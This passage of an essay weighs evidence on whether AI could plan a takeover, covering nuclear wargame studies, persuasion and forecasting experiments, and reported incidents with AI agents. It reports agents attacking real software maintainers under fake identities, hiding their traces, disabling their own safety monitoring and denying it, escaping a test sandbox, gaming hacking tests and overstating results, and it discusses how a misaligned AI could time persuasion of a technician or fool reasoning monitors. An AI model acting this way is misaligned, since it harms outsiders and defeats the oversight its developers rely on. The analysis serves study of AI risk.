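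Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950) in one of those two games and a campaign of limited strikes (725) in the other, and the accident rule raised both choices to 1,000. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Both accidents ended the game with a loss for Gemini, so they may have contributed to two of GPT-5.2's six deadline wins. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post about the study, objects that accidents could only escalate a conflict and that Payne's totals for the models' behaviour include them.

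News coverage focused on another of Payne's findings, that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. This figure counts every action scored at 450 or more, including two kinds of threat, so it may overstate actual use. Counting by game also makes rare choices look common. The average game contained about 31 decisions, and a player who used nuclear weapons in 2% of decisions, independently each time, would use them at least once in about 47% of games that long.

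### Did the rules cause the escalation?

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for about 7% of actions. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but a player who took the rules and briefings seriously had little reason to concede. A side that conceded would lose territory to any opponent that didn't, and according to several briefings, a leader who backed down would lose allies or invite further challenges.

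*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment that also suggests a game's rules influence whether AI players escalate. The players led two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. They found ways out of the crisis, even after League and Dawson gave one side more nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and can't say which of the differences from Payne's game mattered.

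If the objective made the difference, calm behaviour in a game without one is weak evidence that an AI would stay calm while attempting a takeover, because it would then have an objective and its human opponents would be in the way.

Another explanation is that models learn to escalate from their training text. League and Dawson report that Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation to training text that contains far more about threats and deterrence than about how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson saw signs of a related problem in a set of Napoleonic wargames they ran, in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history in this way could do well in a familiar crisis but badly in a new one. There are no historical accounts of a successful AI takeover, so planning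 one would require reasoning beyond past events.

### The same crisis, asked again

A good strategist's advice should change when the facts change and otherwise stay much the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models' advice does this, using 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. About half concern crises that could turn nuclear, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers asked eight models every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

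In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this in 42% of cases. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8–22%, depending on the model.

A model that answers inconsistently may still be choosing well. If two options are about equally good, switching between them does no harm, and being unpredictable can even help in a conflict. Jensen and colleagues didn't define correct answers or have human experts answer the questions, so the results can't show whether the models chose well or were less consistent than people. The results are relevant to the idea of a takeover by many copies of one AI, because copies that had to act without exchanging messages couldn't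 rely on reaching the same decision.

Changes that should make no strategic difference, such as the language of the prompt, can also greatly affect a model's choices. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the final move in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch won immediately, with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent asked each question 30 times in each of four languages. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When its side was already winning, the figures were 40% and 0%.

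The language Sonnet reasoned in affected its decisions more than the language of the question did. When Touchent asked in English, Sonnet launched in 37% of runs if told to reason in Japanese and 93% if told to reason in English. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up the harm to people, which was not in the instructions. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language. GPT-5.2 launched at least 93% of the time even when it was winning, which is consistent with how boldly it acted at the deadlines in Payne's simulations.

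Some of the restraint was a strategic mistake. When Claude Opus 4.6 was losing, it could win only by launching, but in Japanese it declined to launch more than half the time. In one such run, it wrote that a nation that chooses genocide to win doesn't deserve victory. It evidently understood how to win and had a reason not to. Scores in such games therefore reflect both skill and scruples, and a low score is reassuring about a misaligned AI only if the AI lacks the skill or shares the scruples.

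### Fictional stakes

The models know, or can easily guess, that these wars aren't real. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows how much the apparent purpose of a question can matter. Chupilkin asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 under 32 combinations of likely success, public support, casualties and cost.

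Adding a sentence that told the models they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered their average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model became less willing, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped the most, from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the added sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models with it.

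Chupilkin notes that this doesn't prove deception, since a model might take the sentence as a hint about what the questioner wants. The effect can also work in the other direction. A model that treats a crisis as a game may launch weapons it would never recommend using in a real one, and one that suspects a safety test may hide how aggressive it would otherwise be. Either way, behaviour in these experiments is an uncertain guide to what the same model would do with real power.

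### Comparisons with people

Payne's win rates, like chess ratings, measure performance only relative to the other players. Claude's perfect record in open-ended games might reflect great skill or two weak opponents.

In an early comparison with experts, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024, *Human vs. Machine*) had 214 people with backgrounds in national security, in 48 teams, respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did; the figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated discussions contained strangely little disagreement. Describing every member of a simulated team as a pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did.

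The people and models never played against each other, and the researchers designed the crisis to have no best response. The comparison therefore measures how closely the models resembled experts. GPT-4o matched the experts on fewer actions, which could mean it was worse, better or just different. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four exercises. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time. In the second, after events had moved on, agreement fell to 16–33%. Each decision offered three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round.

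*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which an OpenAI model, which the report calls ChatGPT 4.0, played Russia against 15 military representatives of NATO countries. The five turns covered about a day of a crisis that began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, complained to the United Nations, cut oil exports and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. This divided the human players over whether to press on or hold back.

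The AI was better at individual moves than at pursuing an overall aim. Reviewers often couldn't tell what outcome it was working towards, and at one point it proposed an environmental conference with no clear connection to its other moves. Competent steps that don't add up to a strategy are what we would expect if the hopeful argument were right. But the organizers hadn't given the AI a clear objective, and nobody judged who won.

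AI has done much better where it can practise repeatedly against opponents. Lamparth and colleagues point to a system that reached human-level play in 2022 at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances, by combining a language model with reinforcement learning. This supports the view that strategic skill depends on feedback, and suggests that developers could train AI for crises by running thousands of simulated ones, if the simulations were realistic enough.

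The models in Payne's tournament were also older than every model that finished CEO-Bench with more money than it started with. OpenAI's CEO-Bench results improved enormously between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which came after GPT-5.2. Later models may therefore not share GPT-5.2's habit of noticing its mistakes and repeating them, though progress at running a company may not carry over to conflict.

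## Experiments: persuasion and forecasting compared with people

A takeover would involve influencing real people and predicting real events, and researchers can test AI on both without simulating a war. These tests compare AI directly with people, which most of the company simulations didn't do. Researchers can also use them to check Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at either skill.

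### Persuasion in a single conversation

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI matched or beat human persuaders in some early studies and lost to them in others, largely depending on the context. A weakness of the early studies was that the human persuaders often had little reason to try hard.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,242 participants in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-choice questions, and persuaders earned money for steering a quiz taker towards assigned answers, about half of which were wrong. Some quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a human persuader, and others worked alone.

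Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was assigned to argue for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. People also make mistakes on their own, so the clearest measure of deception is how much it lowered accuracy. Quiz takers got 70.2% of questions right alone, 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and 55.1% when Claude did, so Claude lowered accuracy about twice as much as humans did. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 was no better than the human persuaders overall, though it was better at deceiving people.

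The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary online participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) included experts in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

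| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, no individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

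A further experiment gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Talking with a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, compared with 21 pence for talking with Claude Opus 4.6.

### What feedback did for AI and for people

Persuading a stranger in one conversation is close to a checkable task. The person rates a policy before and after, so the researcher knows within 15 minutes how much the conversation changed their mind.

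In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this kind of feedback to make AI more persuasive. They tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

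This raised the effect of open models by 2.3 points on average. It raised the effect of a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained heavily gained about 0.6 points. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one. Instructing a model to provide facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

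Feedback helped the human experts much less. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the returning debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters used 54% more factual claims but were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

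Speed seems to explain most of the remaining gap. The AI answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and listeners mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

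The experiments don't show that AI understands people better than a champion debater does. An AI that had to persuade an official in short messages or face to face might have no advantage. But AI did as well as coached experts even at human speed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is a weak persuader.

### Keeping someone persuaded

The effects of a single conversation fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 people in their later study, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had also become undetectable after about four and a half months.

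An AI that needed an ally for a year would therefore have to keep talking to them, and these experiments didn't test whether the effect lasts over repeated conversations. The quiz results hint that it may fade. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly one point with each question. The decline was significant only when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. After quiz takers confidently rejected one of those answers, their overall compliance with Claude was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Compliance with human persuaders barely fell after such a rejection. Liu and colleagues also found signs that the AI's writing was more repetitive, which may have made its tactics easier to spot.

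Still, 60.5% is about what the human persuaders achieved, so being caught only removed Claude's advantage over people, at least in a quiz where a wrong answer has minor consequences. Someone who caught an AI lying about a plot would presumably react more strongly.

Training an AI to keep allies loyal is much harder than training it to win a conversation. If each attempt lasted six months, developers could run thousands at once but would still wait six months for each round of results. If an ally then changed sides, developers would struggle to tell which of several hundred messages had caused it, or whether a rival had made a better offer. In the policy experiments, by contrast, each listener heard from only one persuader at a time.

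Chatbots do provide one large source of long-range feedback. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, and the companies that run them can see which users still return months later. Training on that information could make an AI very good at keeping people attached to it. That attachment would help an AI keep an accomplice, but it might not be enough, because colleagues and investigators may be trying to win the accomplice back.

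### How to score a forecast

Forecasting gets a delayed but unambiguous correction, because the event either happens or doesn't. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that a government will fall by June scores $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$ on that question if the government falls and $(0.8-0)^2=0.64$ if it survives. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

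ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known comparison of AI and human forecasting. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. A program generates others from data on topics such as share prices and armed conflicts. Epoch AI notes that models can't have seen the answers in training because the events haven't happened yet.

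*ForecastBench* (2024) compared AI models with the general public and with superforecasters, experts who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The best model scored 0.122, about the same as the public's 0.121, while the superforecasters scored 0.096 (lower is better).

### Catching up with the experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap between the best models and superforecasters at 0.017 by the end of 2025. The best models had improved by 0.015 over the previous year, and the institute projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches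 for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. Since the AI systems answer newer questions, the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), the company reported a score of about 0.039 for the superforecasters on market questions in the spring, compared with 0.059 for the best AI. It also noted that three of the four Google DeepMind models that had passed the superforecasters on a provisional ranking in March had dropped back by April. Because many systems enter, some will pass the superforecasters' score by luck.

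Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a different problem with the market questions. Forecasters receive the current market price along with the question, so they can do well by copying it. None of the 527 human and AI entries had reliably beaten that price by August.

In tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, which avoids the problem of old human scores. Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on its own scale, where zero means equal accuracy.

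| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Statistically clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine of the ten in the spring. The spring results covered only 99 shared questions. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of them, but that the bots tended to win by larger margins when they did better. Professionals may therefore still have a small advantage, but they no longer have the large one they had in 2025.

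In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) retracts a judgement from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. At the time of the retraction, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, though de Neufville has been working with a company that makes one of them.

### Distant and rare events

All of these contests score forecasts over weeks or months. The Metaculus spring questions, for example, had answers by May, and ForecastBench adds a system to its main ranking 50 days after submission. Nobody can yet compare today's AI with people on five-year forecasts, because five years haven't passed since it made any. If Barak and Edelman are right about the limits of prediction, AI and people might perform equally on such forecasts because neither can predict that far ahead.

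People get little feedback on long-range forecasts either. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity. Three years later, it could score them on 38 near-term questions, which is very little to learn from. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that the two groups did about equally well on those questions.

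Developers could speed this up by training a model only on text from before, say, 2015, then asking it to predict events in 2020. They would have to exclude any later text that reveals the answers. They would also have few examples to use, since there have been far fewer coups than changes in share prices.

Rare events are hard to learn from even when the answer comes quickly. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 1% while a second says it can't happen. On average, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by only $0.01^2$, or 0.0001. It would take about 1,600 independent questions of this kind for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

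That tiny difference could matter greatly to someone planning a takeover. If a plan faces 100 independent risks, each with a 1% chance of ruining it, it succeeds 37% of the time, but a planner who rounds each risk down to zero expects it always to succeed. An AI could do very well in forecasting tournaments and still make this mistake. The models in Payne's war games lost in a similar way, by failing to protect themselves against an attack they considered unlikely.

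A surprise in AI progress can greatly worsen even top forecasters' scores. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. OpenAI's agents solved one in September, which makes the Brier score for that forecast about 0.90. One miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since 5% events do happen, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

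### What would happen if

A strategist needs to know how its own actions would change events. This calls for conditional forecasts, such as how likely a government is to fall if its finance minister resigns. Even these can mislead the strategist about what forcing the resignation would cause, because a minister may resign when the government is already collapsing.

In the 2024 ForecastBench results, GPT-4o was the best model on a set that included questions about combinations of events, but its score of 0.130 was well behind the superforecasters' 0.076 and the public's 0.096 (lower is better). Alexander reports that about a year before the November 2026 essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters, but they expected it to improve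 gradually.

Forecasters get poor feedback on such forecasts because the government either loses its minister or doesn't, and nobody sees the alternative. The institute is avoiding this problem by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build rival civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to measure its effect. They are doing this to test AI, but developers could use the same method to train it. It is unknown whether skill at predicting *Freeciv* would help with predicting a real cabinet.

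### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

*AI is not normal technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. For forecasting, that is still too strong. The best AI systems match trained people but haven't clearly passed them, and neither beats market prices, as one would expect if there were little left to gain. But AI went from the general public's level to the experts' in about two years, and at that rate it should be visibly ahead by late 2027. If progress instead stalls near the human level, Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a limit will look much stronger.

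The evidence counts more heavily against their prediction about persuasion. AI has beaten debaters and professional fundraisers. But the prediction was about outdoing trained people at getting others to act against their own interest, and neither of the closest tests measures exactly that. In one, Claude's false answers cost quiz takers money, but the people it was compared with had no special training. The other used professional fundraisers, but giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly acting against one's own interest. It would be difficult to run an ethical experiment in which AI talks people into something that seriously harms them.

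The lack of feedback therefore offers no protection against an AI that only has to persuade someone in one typed conversation or predict next month's events. It may still offer some protection when the AI must keep an accomplice loyal for a year, judge a remote danger or predict the effects of its own intervention, although human defenders also get little practice at these tasks.

If a misaligned AI only needed a technician to unlock a server room, it could talk to them shortly beforehand, so that they acted while its influence was strongest. Any doubts they had a month later wouldn't matter. A plan that needed the technician to keep quiet for a year would be much riskier.

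## Deployed systems: what AI agents have done outside simulations

In July 2026, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. This happened during a hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was conducting with internet access switched on. Most of the well-documented cases of agents acting against outsiders come from tests like this one rather than ordinary use. These cases still provide evidence that company simulations and war games can't, because the people the agents dealt with were real and could refuse.

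### An attack on a software project

UK AISI asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran two versions of this exercise a total of 122 times, with seven models, and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, which was tested in 43. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

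In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. According to Anthropic's account, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods. When those failed, it noticed that a machine on the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code to a project there, expecting the machine to download it, and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human. After an outside developer tested other code that Mythos 5 had uploaded and warned the maintainers, Mythos 5 created a second identity to vouch for the change.

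The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A maintainer refused the code, and Mythos 5 was still pressing the maintainers when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the system on July 28, three days after the first unauthorized actions, and stopped every run within an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it thought several cases came close because vigilant staff had stopped the agent where no technical barrier would have. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs an agent acted this way even when it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

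Much of this looks like strategic skill. Mythos 5 pursued one aim through a series of setbacks, changed its approach when people resisted and tried to hide what it had done. But the plan rested on a mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the agent had picked the project by searching GitHub for names that fitted the theme of the exercise, and that the maintainer had no connection with the exercise. Even if the maintainer had approved the code, there was no particular reason why the machine Mythos 5 wanted to reach would have downloaded it.

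Anthropic recounts that another autonomous agent, operating outside any test, published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a tool for drawing graphs, after he rejected its code. The agent was trying to change his mind, but the attack was a crude way to seek his cooperation, and it made the dispute public.

### Ignoring the evidence

Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a character invented for the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested how much evidence it would take to change the agent's behaviour. They replayed the run with simulated tools, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. Agents on long jobs rely on a summary of their earlier work, and the researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real.

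After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 replays that contained all 16 edits. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays. Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they acknowledged, when asked, that they would harm real people.

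Mythos 5's justifications were often poor. Most often, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted the project, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think a tendency to complete assigned tasks probably drives it, though they lack the information about training that would confirm this.

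Mythos 5 used this belief as an excuse, but its plan also depended on the belief, because breaking into an unrelated person's project wouldn't lead to the data. It changed tactics readily but never gave up its first assumption about what it was attacking. An agent that reasons this way will sometimes stick to a plan after the evidence has ruled it out, which is a clear form of strategic unreliability. Yet, as in the company simulations and Payne's war games, the agent could state the relevant facts and didn't act on them.

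Edits to the agent's reasoning seem to have had more effect before the attack began than after. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the agent's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the agent stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edits showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the agent had built up a kind of "momentum".

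Momentum could make a misaligned AI easier to catch, because the AI would keep going when a better strategist would withdraw and wait. The AI would also be harder to talk out of an attack.

### How far ahead did the agents plan?

AISI concluded that Mythos 5 acted as it did to complete the exercise. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about four earlier incidents in which its models broke into real systems. All four happened during hacking exercises that a partner company had mistakenly connected to the internet. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

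In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its targets as real, but it continued in most replays. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercises, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide evidence.

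Agents in the AISI incident went further on the last two points. One used false identities and left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. A plan can therefore outlast the agent that started it, even if each agent cares only about its own run.

SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's agents edited a public wiki from May 24 to June 22, 2026. Some of the pages let agents work out when their sessions were about to end. A wiki moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting the agents' edits, and backup pages then appeared. OpenAI treated this as a research question, not a security incident.

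Four weeks is much longer than any of Anthropic's runs, and the backups suggest the agents had some foresight about what the moderator would do. But this is weak evidence of a four-week plan, because agents that can read one another's notes may keep something going for weeks while each thinks no further ahead than its own job.

In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment that had no direct internet access and entered the internal datasets of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that they had to combine several security weaknesses to get there. According to the essay *The Hugging Face Incident*, the models were trying to get the answer to a cybersecurity problem and did so in ways their makers never intended. In its technical report, OpenAI calls persistence valuable but warns that it can amplify misalignment.

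Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

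Two later cases are more directly relevant to takeover because they involved the agents' own supervision. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. An AI planning a takeover would want weaker monitoring, but so might an agent that found that the monitoring obstructed its task. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

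These cases make premise 3 less reassuring about smaller harms. Agents with no known plan beyond their tasks entered company databases and a government portal, mostly through technical skill. They did not show that they could keep what they had gained if people who knew about it resisted, which a takeover would require.

### Attacks by people using AI

AI makes a difference even when people choose the targets and the plan. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

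This fits the argument that speed and numbers can make up for strategy that is only ordinary. But the centre also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. An attacker who makes a thousand familiar attempts will find the organizations that neglected their defences, but will do much less well against the well-defended ones, which a takeover would also have to get past.

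### Shopkeeping and research

Agents have looked less impressive in ordinary jobs. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. Customers also talked it into discounts. After one pointed out that nearly all customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

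People can influence an AI agent as well as be influenced by it. In the shop, Anthropic's staff were better at persuading the agent than it was at managing them, although they had no more experience than it did of running a shop with an AI in charge. The result is old, however, and later models have done far better in simulated businesses.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard the research group expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its work. Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key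 findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

A month earlier, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

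Relying on a first attempt and overrating the result would be serious faults in a strategist. Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it clung to its first theory about the software project. The models failed to invent a training method seemingly because they lacked judgement about which ideas to try and when to abandon them. Scarce feedback is a poor explanation for that failure, because they could run experiments and measure how well each idea worked.

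### What the record leaves out

People know about these incidents because somebody detected them, and an agent with more strategic skill would be harder to detect. The record therefore probably makes agents look clumsier than they are. Let $x$ be the true share of incidents that involve skilful conduct, and let $d_s$ and $d_c$ be the chances that people detect a skilful and a clumsy incident. The share of skilful incidents among those that people know about is then

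$$\frac{x\,d_s}{x\,d_s+(1-x)\,d_c}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all incidents are skilful, and that people detect 10% of the skilful ones and 80% of the clumsy ones. Then only 11% of the known incidents would be skilful. If there were ten skilful incidents, there would be a 35% chance that people detected none of them.

Even conspicuous behaviour has taken a while to discover. Bot Mutiny mentions that a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide during a test, and that the incident took two months to detect and report. Anthropic didn't find one of its four break-ins, which happened in January, until August. A volunteer wiki moderator seems to have noticed OpenAI's agents on the site before the company intervened.

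Searching complete records reduces this bias, because an agent that fools a maintainer still leaves its actions in the transcript. AISI reviewed all 122 runs of its exercise and later scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. This is fairly good evidence that those records don't contain many undetected break-ins of the same kind.

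It is weaker evidence about subtle conduct, such as slightly misleading advice, which may not leave any unusual traffic. An automated reviewer can also accept an agent's excuses. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the malicious package because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims about a simulation. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Asking the agent is unreliable too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in another set of AISI tests cheated on hacking tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

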